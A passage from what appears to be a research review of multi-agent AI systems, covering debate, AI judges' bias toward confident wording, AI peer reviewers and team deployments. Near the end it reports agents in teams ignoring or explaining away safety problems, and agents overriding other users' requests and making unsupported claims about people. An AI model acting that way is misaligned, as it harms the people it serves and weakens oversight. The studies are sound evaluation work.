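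A much simpler rule, acting only when the top option's average probability is at least 95%, works nearly as well. It withheld 79.4% of the wrong consensus answers and 26.8% of the correct ones. Conformal prediction adds the guarantee and a shortlist for the reviewer.

The number of options kept also shows whether debate made the panel's probabilities more informative. In all five subjects, the sets of kept options contained the right answer about 95% of the time both before and after debate. In physics the sets became much smaller, so the panel's increased confidence after debate was justified. The same happened in chemistry and, to a lesser extent, in maths. In law the sets stayed about the same size, and in health they grew.

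### How general the rise in confidence is

Wang and colleagues' thresholds give the broadest evidence that discussion makes a panel surer of its mistakes. In law, the threshold for the 95% target fell from 2.0% before debate to 0.3% afterwards. Each figure is roughly the highest probability the panel gave to the right answer on the 5% of questions where it did worst. The threshold fell in seven of the eight subjects, all except maths, and on two further benchmarks. It fell even in physics, where debate made the panel's probabilities more useful overall. These experiments had no reflection control either, so some of the change may come from answering repeatedly.

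Average stated confidence is less consistent. It rose clearly among debaters who were assigned sides they could not change and who bet on their own success. In teams of small models that claimed near certainty from the start, it barely differed from the confidence stated under self-correction. Initial confidence also varies between models. When Prasad and Nguyen had copies of the same model debate each other, average opening bets ranged from 43 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 77 for a small DeepSeek model, and they found no link between overconfidence and a model's size or type.

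The evidence therefore does not support a general rule that discussion raises confidence. Assigning agents a side probably strengthens the effect, but none of these studies gave the same agents the same questions with and without an assigned side. The evidence that the task matters is clearer. Debate made confidence more informative on physics, chemistry and the MMLU questions, where agents can check an answer by calculation or against known facts. It made little difference or made confidence less informative on law, health and the classification of opinions. On those tasks especially, higher confidence after a discussion is no reason to trust the answer more.

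## Studies of how people and AI judges rate the output

Many tasks, such as writing a business plan, a research summary or a review of a scientific paper, have no answer key. People or AI judges have to rate the output instead, so anything that raises their ratings looks like an improvement, even if the output is no better.

Judges who can't check an answer have to rely on visible clues. Length suggests effort, numbered steps suggest careful thought, and firm wording suggests strong evidence. These clues are reasonable with human writers, who usually need to know a subject to write about it at length. But a language model can add all three to a wrong answer in seconds. Suppose one agent correctly says the treasure chest holds "probably 595" gems, and another sets out four steps that lead to 560. A judge who doesn't redo the sum may well prefer the wrong answer.

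Some evidence suggests that length and style affect AI judges in this way. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Kousha and Thelwall that, in many fields, ChatGPT's ratings of research were more closely linked to a text's length and complexity than experts' ratings were. This is only a correlation, and longer papers may contain more research. Rewriting the same paper is a better test. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that AI reviewers gave papers significantly higher scores after a language model had changed the papers' style.

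### Confident and cautious versions of one paper

Macharla Vasu and colleagues directly tested the effect of confident wording, using 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference that had accepted half of them. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper once in confident language and once in cautious language, with instructions to leave the claims and evidence unchanged. In one sample passage, the confident version says a task "poses a clear methodological challenge" and the cautious one says it "appears challenging". Six AI models reviewed each version separately and scored it from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted a score above 4.5 as acceptance. The table gives percentages of papers. Where the first two columns don't add up to 100, the rest are ties.

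| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Accepted only in confident version | Accepted only in cautious version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 8 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 6 | 21.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36 | 27 | 15.1 | 10.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 52 | 9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55 | 19 | 19.6 | 7.9 |

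All six models favoured the confident version, which scored higher 1.3 to 7.0 times as often as the cautious one. Gemma and Qwen accepted almost every paper, so they rarely changed a decision. Some of the other changes are noise, since a model's score varies when it reviews the same text again. Gemini's scores varied most, which helps explain why so many of its decisions changed.

The effect comes mostly from the models penalising caution. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedges (words such as "may" and "appears") per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the original papers and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confident versions significantly above them. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three models used in that test. Removing words that stress certainty significantly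 changed only Claude Sonnet's scores. *When AI reviews science* (2026) also reports that AI reviewers penalised cautious wording and scored bold wording about the same as neutral wording.

Marking down a hedged paper can be reasonable, because an author who writes "may improve accuracy" might know of a weakness that a reviewer can't see. The cautious versions also scored lower than the confident ones on an automatic check of factual consistency (0.895 against 0.965), so the rewriting may have changed their meaning slightly. But both versions presented the same evidence, and the reviewers had the whole paper. The reviewers also judged the methods, theory and contribution of the confident versions more favourably, so the wording changed their view of the research as well as of the writing.

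In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), AI models graded job interview answers, and Llama 3.3 70B gave confident answers an average of 3.74 and hedged ones 2.44. The paired answers differ slightly in content as well as wording. In one sample pair, both candidates describe breaking problems down and finding efficient solutions, but only the confident one mentions algorithms. Differences like this could account for a small part of the gap.

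An AI judge can agree well with people and still favor confident wording. Claude Sonnet's scores matched human reviewers' scores better than the reviewers' scores matched one another (0.882 against 0.835 on the study's measure of alignment), but it had the strongest relative preference for confident wording of the six models.

### People and AI models as judges of a debate

In most of the debates described so far, the agents themselves settle on an answer. In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed a different kind of debate to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two agents argue for opposite answers and never switch sides, and a less capable judge decides between them.

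Experiments in 2024 suggested that debate between models helps a judge most when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. Khan and colleagues gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see. Debates between strong models then helped weaker models judge correctly, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Kenton and colleagues found that when the debaters had no such advantage, debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge to answer directly.

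*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro and colleagues, tests debate in which the debaters have no text hidden from the judges. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement over three rounds, using at most 100 words per turn. Judges chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, both before and after reading the debate. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single adviser argued for one statement, which could be the false one, and the judge could ask questions.

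The five human experiments had 507 participants in total, including 92 in the main debate test and 80 in the consultancy. The AI judges in this table had no special instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58.2 | 67.9 |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57.4 | 73.4 |
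| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | 87.2 | 87.1 |
| GPT-4o, debate | 86.4% | 84.8% | 89.5 | 89.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | 96.1 | 96.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.8% | 91.3% | 94.6 | 95.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | 86.0 | 84.7 |

Debate helped people choose the true statement. Nineteen of the 92 switched to it from the false one, and four switched the other way. The participants started below 50% partly because the researchers had balanced the sample so that about half held a false belief about the general topic. With so few people, their final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing.

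Consultancy raised people's confidence by 16 points without making them more accurate. Similarly, when groups of human judges discussed a debate they had all read, their confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1 while their accuracy stayed at about 62–63%. People's confidence was therefore a poor guide to whether a procedure had helped them, though within the debate experiments their more confident answers were more often right.

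The AI judges already knew most of the answers, which left debate little room to help. Of the models in the table, only GPT-5.2 changed significantly. To create more mistakes to correct, Carro and colleagues told half of the AI judges to hold a false belief about the general topic and the other half a true one. Among judges with the false belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%.

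With these assigned beliefs, confidence fell after the debate for every model in the table, by between 1 and 8 points, even in groups whose accuracy improved. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, for example, had an average confidence of 84.5 before reading the debate, 80.0 afterwards and 81.6 after discussing it as a panel. The drop didn't make the judges' confidence more informative. After the panel discussion, the confidence of panels made up of copies of one model no longer separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.44 or 0.48 depending on panel size. The confidence of panels of different models still separated them slightly, at 0.59 and 0.61.

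The judges' confidence depended more on the beliefs they were assigned than on whether an answer was right. They were about 10 points more confident in answers that fitted their assigned belief than in answers that didn't, but only 3.5 points more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. Confidence ratings might be more useful from judges without assigned beliefs.

Discussion improved the accuracy of seven-judge panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but accuracy in panels of seven copies of one model went from 50.9% to 48.1%. Outvoted judges in the panels of copies gave up right answers more often than wrong ones (16.5% against 8.6%), while those in the mixed panels gave up wrong answers more often (27.8% against 11.1%). The judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, so the differences between models may not explain all of the benefit.

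### Eight AI reviewers of the same papers

Mixing models helped those panels, but it may not be enough when the models all miss the same problems. Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Second Opinions or Echoes?* with eight models from different developers and 1,404 papers submitted to six machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. The models wrote separate reviews, then went through the later stages of a real conference, in which authors reply, reviewers discuss the paper and an area chair (a senior reviewer) decides.

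Each model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as other human reviewers' did. But the eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 people would, because their errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. By the formula for effective independent votes, an error correlation of 0.24 to 0.33 would reduce eight voters to that number. The formula applies only roughly here, because it compares the panel with fully independent voters, and human reviewers' errors are also correlated. The eight models' combined reviews still missed 33–47% of the weaknesses human reviewers raised.

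After the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026). The article also describes a test in which nine AI models acted as area chairs. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when given AI reviews, and on 5.8% when given the human reviews.

Human decisions are an unreliable standard, however. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes two experiments in which NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, sent the same submissions to two separate committees. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted (49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021). Some of the AI panel's apparent errors may therefore be sound judgments. The count of missed weaknesses also leaves out valid problems that only the models found.

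Another reason the area chair test favours the human reviews is that the conferences used those reviews to make their decisions. An AI chair that read them was therefore more likely to reach the same decision, whether or not it was correct.

The finding about convergence is stronger. Random noise in the human ratings would lower the models' agreement with people both before and after the models read one another's reviews, but it wouldn't hide a real improvement across 1,404 papers. If discussion had helped the models recognise good papers, their ratings should have moved at least slightly towards the human ones, unless the human reviewers all shared the same bias.

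Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including making the panel more varied, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both made the models' judgments independent and improved the panel's scores.

Models from different developers don't always agree. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers rated 150 papers. Four of them gave 80–99% of the papers a "weak accept" or better, while the other two did so for only 7–17%. Reviewers that differ in how generous they are can still overlook the same problem.

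### Polished criticism and useful criticism

The criticism that a reviewer writes in a multi-agent system also needs to be judged. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews of research articles with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews did better on every measure King and Worthington constructed. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that both an AI judge and former journal editors preferred the AI reviews in most blind comparisons.

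These preferences may partly reflect polish. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that an AI judge may favour AI reviews because AI models reason in similar ways. Li also argues that editors can't judge the scientific depth of a review if they haven't read the paper as closely as its authors or reviewers.

Authors know their papers well, but they have reason to like a review that requires little work from them. Li describes a study by Lemberger and colleagues in which authors rated human reviews higher than AI reviews on everything except clarity and politeness, which have little to do with the science. In a larger study by Biswas and colleagues, the AAAI-26 conference added an AI review to the human reviews of 22,977 papers, and the authors who answered a survey preferred the AI reviews in more categories than the human ones. They said the AI reviews' main weaknesses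 were poor judgment of the big picture, nitpicking and excessive length.

The complaint that AI reviewers nitpick is consistent with how often they criticize appendices, where a real fault may not affect the paper's main result. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) reports that the latest GPT and Claude models draw more than half of their criticisms from appendices, while human reviewers in earlier years drew only 8.4% of theirs from there. The human figure has since risen to 27.6%, perhaps because many reviewers now ask an AI model for weaknesses to mention.

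Planting a known error in an article shows more directly whether a reviewer can find a serious flaw. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) describes a test with 200 articles from 20 journals, including Nature, Science and Cell. Four AI models reviewed each published article, then a copy with one serious flaw added to its methods or statistics. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of reviews of the published versions. Individual models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the planted flaws.

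Published articles can contain real mistakes, so some of the harsh reviews may have been fair. But even the best model missed about four in ten of the planted flaws. A long list of criticisms is therefore poor evidence that a reviewer has found the most serious problem, and the same probably applies when one agent reviews another's draft.

### Better-rated reasoning and investment returns

One way to judge a rating is to see whether it predicts something that matters. Huang, Alrassan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading*, did this at Stanford University with simulated share portfolios. Agents with roles such as value investor, risk manager and technical analyst proposed portfolios, criticised one another's proposals and revised their own. The system either averaged their final portfolios or had an AI judge combine them. The largest tests used 35 market scenarios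 from 2021 to 2025 and simulated each portfolio over one quarter at historical prices.

GPT-5 scored the agents' reasoning from 0 to 1 on its logic, evidence, treatment of alternatives and claims about causes. More detailed prompts raised the average score from 0.72 to 0.84. Across 210 runs, though, the score's correlations with total return (0.03) and with the Sharpe ratio (0.07), which measures return relative to risk, were not distinguishable from zero.

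The rise in scores came from the prompts rather than the debate, since scores were highest in the first round and fell in later rounds. The prompts also included instructions to use the same ideas about causation that the marking scheme rewarded, and to label claims and evidence. Some of the gain may therefore only reflect the agents following the marking scheme.

The detailed prompts changed what the agents bought. When the system averaged the portfolios without debate, the most detailed prompts reduced volatility from 0.21 to 0.18, partly because the agents kept 17% of the money in cash instead of 8%. The average return was 4.1% a quarter, almost the same as with basic prompts (4.2%). A middle version, with instructions about causal reasoning but a looser format, returned slightly more, at 4.6%.

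Returns are a noisy test of reasoning because luck affects whether an investment makes money, however carefully it was chosen. If skill explained 2% of the variation in quarterly returns and luck the rest, even a perfect measure of skill would have a correlation of only √0.02, or about 0.14, with returns. If we treat the 210 runs as independent, the 95% range around the observed correlation of 0.03 is about −0.11 to 0.16, so the data can't rule out such an effect. The true range is probably wider because many runs shared the same scenarios. Some of the outcomes may also have been in the model's training data.

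Comparing two runs of the same scenario removes much of the luck, since both face the same market. Across 105 such pairs, changes in the reasoning score still had almost no correlation with changes in return (0.01) or in the Sharpe ratio (−0.02). That makes a large effect less likely, but there could still be a small one.

The test is fair for the narrower question of whether an investor can use the reasoning score to pick better portfolios. In these experiments, the score did not help. The debate portfolios also beat an equal split between the available shares only 33% of the time, so a well-argued case for a portfolio was no sign that it would beat this simple strategy.

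### Safeguards for grading

Even when answers are anonymous and share a format, a grader can often guess from their length and style which system wrote each one. One editor should therefore revise all the answers to the same word limit and rules about hedging, and someone else should check that the editor hasn't changed any claims. Reporting grades for both the original and the edited answers would show how much of a system's lead comes from presentation.

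Researchers can also test the grader by giving it confident and cautious versions of the same answer in separate sessions. If its scores differ, the same bias will affect comparisons between systems. Macharla Vasu and colleagues checked that this kind of test can detect a bias. They told three AI reviewers to put substantial weight on style, and the reviewers then preferred papers in native-sounding English 2.2 to 6.8 times as often as versions that sounded less native. Without the instruction, the reviewers showed almost no preference.

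A judge comparing two answers should see them in both orders. One small Llama model that Carro and colleagues tested was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second.

Researchers can plant errors in answers so that they know in advance some of what a reviewer should find. They should mix the flawed answers with sound copies of the same answers, because a reviewer that objects to everything will catch every flaw. If a reviewer objects to 30 of 50 flawed answers and 25 of their 50 sound copies, the flaws account for only about five of its objections. Researchers can also plant an error in a multi-agent system's first draft to test whether the system improves the substance of an answer or only its presentation. If the error remains in the final answer but the rating has gone up, the system has improved the presentation without correcting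 the error.

Claims that an AI judge is as good as a person need a fair human comparison. An average of several people's ratings is less noisy than one person's rating, so a judge can look better than any individual simply because researchers compare it with the average. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) describes a case where GPT-4 seemed to agree with human ratings significantly better than people agreed with one another, but the difference was no longer significant when researchers measured the human baseline in the same way. The paper recommends publishing each person's ratings and separately reporting the items on which people disagree.

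For forecasts, medical decisions and investments, the best check is often to wait for the outcome. Researchers should choose the outcome and the date in advance, and keep the ratings from anyone who could influence the result. They also need enough cases. Detecting a correlation of 0.14 with 80% probability takes about 400 independent decisions, far more than the 35 market scenarios in the portfolio study.

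## Evidence from systems in real use

Companies use multi-agent systems for jobs such as researching a market, building an application or searching large programs for security flaws, which are much longer than benchmark questions. But developers often report these systems' results without testing a simpler method on the same budget.

### Anthropic's research system

In June 2025 Anthropic reported that its research system, with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and copies of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, did 90.2% better than a single Claude Opus 4 agent on an internal set of research tasks. Anthropic didn't give either system's score. If the maximum was 100%, the single agent scored at most 52.6%, because a 90.2% gain on anything higher would exceed the maximum.

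The team probably also used many more tokens. Anthropic's single agents typically use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%.

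Extra computation is therefore a likely explanation for much of the gain, though the 80% comes from a different test and is only a correlation. We also can't tell from it whether a single agent could have used the extra tokens well. The system cuts off the lead agent's context at 200,000 tokens, while each subagent starts with an empty context and sends back only its findings. A fair control would give one agent the team's token budget and let it save notes outside its context, as the lead agent does with its plan.

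An AI judge graded the reports on factual accuracy, citations, completeness, quality of sources and efficient use of tools. Early versions of the system tended to choose websites designed to rank high in search results over more authoritative sources such as academic papers. Human testers noticed this, but the automated tests had missed it. A report can cite a source for every claim and still be unreliable if the sources are poor.

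Early versions also wasted many agents, and some started 50 subagents for a simple query. When the lead agent gave only a brief instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic responded with rules for how many agents to use, such as one for simple fact-finding and more than ten only for complex research.

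The subagents in this system could not talk to one another, so its gain can't have come from debate between them. It came from searching in parallel, the lead agent's use of the results, or the larger budget. The lead agent can add depth by using one set of findings to decide what to search for next, but a single agent can do that too.

### The same model alone and as a team

OpenAI and Anthropic now sell models with a built-in team mode, in which a lead agent hands parts of a task to subagents. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compares this mode with the same model working alone. GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each built 50 web applications from written specifications, at two levels of reasoning effort. Browser agents then tested each application by clicking through it, and the score is the share of tests it passed, so a well-written explanation could not raise the score.

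| Model and effort | Score, alone | Score, team | Cost per app, alone | Cost per app, team | Minutes, alone | Minutes, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | $1.22 | $3.07 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | $4.82 | $8.54 | 38 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | $4.08 | $9.10 | 20 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | $23.77 | $122 | 75 | 174 |

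Only Sol's gain of 7.3 points at medium effort was statistically significant (95% range 2.3 to 12.4), and it remained so after correcting for four comparisons. But the team cost two and a half times as much as the single agent.

The table allows a rough comparison at equal cost. If a user ran Sol alone, at maximum effort on 51% of the applications and at medium effort on the rest, the average cost would be about $3.07, the same as for the medium-effort team, and the expected score would be about 83.5%. The team's lead would shrink from 7.3 points to 1.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team was much faster than a single agent at maximum effort, though, so it is a reasonable choice for someone in a hurry.

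The user could have bought two medium-effort attempts for the price of one Sol team and kept the better application. Vals AI did not test this option.

Most of the teams' extra cost came from resending the same text to the model. Each subagent has its own copy of the specification and its own working notes, which the system resends with every call. At maximum effort, Opus's subagents together processed a median of 224 million tokens of this repeated text per application, compared with 55 million for the single agent.

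Sol's lead agent divided the application among parallel subagents within minutes and tested the result itself. Opus's lead agent usually began by writing down how the parts should fit together, then used several rounds of builders and testers. This made Opus's teams slower than its single agents. Each of the eight setups ran only once, so the data can't show which approach is better.

The way a team of agents is organised can change what it costs. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, describes a test at Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. Older and newer versions of Cursor's agent teams built the database program SQLite from scratch. The newer teams coordinated better and produced work of similar quality at a fraction of the cost. The test compared two kinds of team, so it doesn't show that either would beat a single agent.

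### A wide search for software flaws

Anthropic usually looks for security flaws by giving each agent its own part of a program to search alone. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares this method with a coordinated group, in which 45 agents with identical prompts searched 15 open-source projects and shared a forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which flaws were new and valid. Both methods used the model Claude Mythos Preview.

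| | Coordinated group | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Output tokens | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Output tokens per flaw | about 100,000 | about 310,000 |
| Where the agents could look | Anywhere in the projects | Assigned core directories |

The group found nearly 13 times as many flaws as the independent agents, with about four times as many tokens. But the independent agents were told to look in the core directories, and roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside them. If we count only the flaws inside those directories, the group used about 200,000 tokens per flaw, and Anthropic judges the two methods comparable.

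Much of the group's advantage therefore came from its freedom to search where flaws were easier to find. Agents that look in more places find more flaws, even if none of them reasons through more steps. To show greater depth, the group would have had to find flaws that take a longer chain of reasoning, with one agent building on another's partial result. Anthropic notes that these agents didn't directly rely on one another's work, so a flaw that one agent missed didn't undermine the others' searches.

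Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the group missed nine of the 21 that the independent agents found, despite its larger budget. Because the two methods complement each other, a company that wants to find as many flaws as possible has reason to use both.

Communication may still have helped. Agents in the group built their own tools and learned to specialise in particular types of flaw. The comparison lacks a control group of 45 independent agents with the same 27 million tokens and the same freedom to choose where to search. Anthropic also doesn't report how many false findings the agents' reviews removed, which would have shown whether the reviews helped.

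The group's results depended heavily on model quality. A coordinated group using Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Mythos Preview found 41 flaws.

### Building on one another's work

Coordination is harder when one agent's work depends on another's. In a second experiment, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. The games were all bad, whether the agents chose their own teams, had set roles or worked under a "CEO" agent.

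The agents' code changes show how they worked together. Groups of 80 agents running two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed 876 and 980 changes, but few became part of the game because they often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided such conflicts mostly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high rate of accepted changes with substantial work on shared files. A system can therefore have many agents and a busy record of activity while hardly any agent builds on another's work.

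Copies of a model also tend to make the same early choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked another group to make something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of project. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could communicate.

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that agents can build on one another's discoveries. The agents had no assigned roles and shared their findings through a common directory while they worked. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, a team matched the success rate of about four times as many independent agents, and the advantage grew with team size. Teams also reliably solved a task that no single agent could.

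Similar gains appeared on research-style tasks. Four communicating agents wrote a 1,957-byte program that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. The best program from four independent agents was 3,160 bytes, and the best known human solution was 2,461 bytes. On a shape-packing puzzle, the communicating agents scored 0.922 and the best independent agent scored 0.893.

Park and colleagues compared the team with the best of the independent results, which is a harder test for the team than a comparison with a vote. The test also fits the definition of depth better than the search for flaws does, because one agent can build on another's discovery. But a single agent can also build on its own discoveries, so the best test of what communication adds would give one agent the whole team's budget for a single long run.

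The agents also had reliable feedback, which most debaters lack. An agent can see from a program's size or a packing score whether an idea worked, however confident whoever proposed it was. Park and colleagues warn that independent agents may do better when computation is limited or there is no clear measure of progress.

### Facts held by different agents

Anthropic also tested whether groups of agents can pool information. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates, Ann and Ben. All four know the same two points in Ann's favour, and each also knows a different point in Ben's favour. Ben has four points in total, but each agent starts out knowing only one of them. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the group can identify the better candidate only by combining what its members know.

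Anthropic ran 400 of these decisions with each model, on matters such as hiring, investment and buying property. The four agents in each group discussed the decision and then voted. A majority chose the better option about 85% of the time in groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents, but only 17% to 36% of the time in groups running the other models. If four agents voted by coin toss, a majority would choose the better option 31% of the time. One agent with all the facts got nearly every decision right, so the groups went wrong because they failed to share or use the facts.

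For Mythos 5, discussion helped in a way that voting on the first answers could not, because each agent's own facts favoured the wrong option. Agents that hold different information can learn from one another. But even this group did worse than a single agent that had all the facts, so when the information fits in one context, it is better to put it there than to rely on discussion to bring it out.

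Agents also have to judge whether a report is true. In another of Anthropic's tests, one agent made decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout sometimes lied, and its lies eventually contradicted the honest reports. Mythos 5 stayed about 85% accurate as the lies became more frequent, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. More scepticism would help here but could hurt in the hidden-profile test, where the group may need to believe one member over the apparent consensus.

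### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics offers the strongest check on a team's work. In the programming language Lean, a computer checks every step of a proof, so it doesn't matter how confident the agents are or how many agree. Human experts, by contrast, spent two months checking Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem before a question exposed a critical gap. Wiles published a corrected proof in 1995.

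In September 2026 Anthropic released the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, using about six billion output tokens. In November *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) described a second run with one lead agent and 999 helpers. It took 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens and produced a proof one seventh as long.

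The company Axiom Math worked on a larger proof, the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean code.

The teams' most obvious contribution is speed. A thousand agents working for 28.7 hours do 28,700 agent-hours of work, which would take one agent more than three years at the same average pace.

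A proof is a long chain of reasoning, but it leaves more for parallel agents to do than the treasure chest problem does, because mathematicians can state a theorem before they prove it. One agent can use the statement in its own proof while another is still trying to prove the theorem. These statements play the same role as the short summaries that let parallel agents solve the parity problem.

The first Fermat team needed a good record of these links. In Anthropic's early attempts, the agents soon lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after they switched to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University's DAPLab. DAPLab (2026) describes it as a tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. Agents could use it to see which theorems still needed a proof and to find earlier results to reuse.

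The November team used a shared database instead of Prove2Me to claim tasks and exchange notes. It also had a newer model, a list of 60 statements to prove, and 47 lemmas (smaller theorems) already proved in the first run. Because of these differences, comparing the two runs can't show how much the larger team added.

Agents in the first Fermat run also checked one another's statements, according to Anthropic's account of the project. These checks are useful because Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Testa (2026) warns in *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2* that statements and definitions written by AI are more prone to this kind of error than those written by people.

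For Fermat's Last Theorem, a mistaken intermediate definition could waste effort but not make the final result false, because Lean checked the whole proof and a separate program confirmed that the final statement matched the standard one. The statement of the classification is harder to check because it depends on correct definitions of many complicated groups.

The teams had existing proofs to follow, so their task was to write out a known argument in full detail, which is difficult but different from discovering a new one. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads a human effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, said the result shows nothing about mathematics but a great deal about what formalisation can now do.

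Axiom's project uncovered 34 noteworthy departures from the published record that the team had to resolve, and it led to a new result in group theory. The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, uses an alternative route. These corrections improved the substance of the proof, but the credit belongs to a combination of agents, human experts and a checker that accepts no gaps. A single agent working through the same steps in Lean would have met the same gaps.

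Google (2026) reports that teams of agents running Gemini 3.7 Flash also solved seven open problems, including Knuth's Cycles Conjecture, whose proof Lean verified. The verification shows that the proof is correct, but finding out whether the problem needed a team would require a single-agent run with a similar budget.

### Who is responsible for checking

Most workplace tasks have no proof checker, so some agent must be responsible for checking for mistakes. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) examines why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent. Its tasks include building a news recommender, writing ten kinds of consulting proposal, and building software to prioritise patients with possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

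Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check for safety failures that affected the whole system. They also more often ignored problems that arose, explained them away or treated them as another agent's responsibility. More capable models did not consistently have a smaller gap. Claude Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another.

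Having agents critique one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. Making one agent the safety lead did restore the single agent's standard of safety, as did having a coordinator publish written safety requirements. Both changes made it clear what someone had to check.

These results concern safe conduct rather than accuracy, since an agent could give a correct answer and still ignore a safety problem. The same diffusion of responsibility might let factual errors through, because each agent may leave checking the figures to another, but the study did not measure that. Researchers could test this by planting errors in drafts and comparing teams with and without a named checker.

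Teams also struggle when their agents work for different people. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, simulated four everyday situations in which several users shared something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people.

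A team leader and clear priorities helped the agents share a budget. The researchers also reran failed group food orders, both unchanged and with agents blocked from ordering until they had read their messages. More orders succeeded with the block, so a second attempt alone does not explain the improvement.
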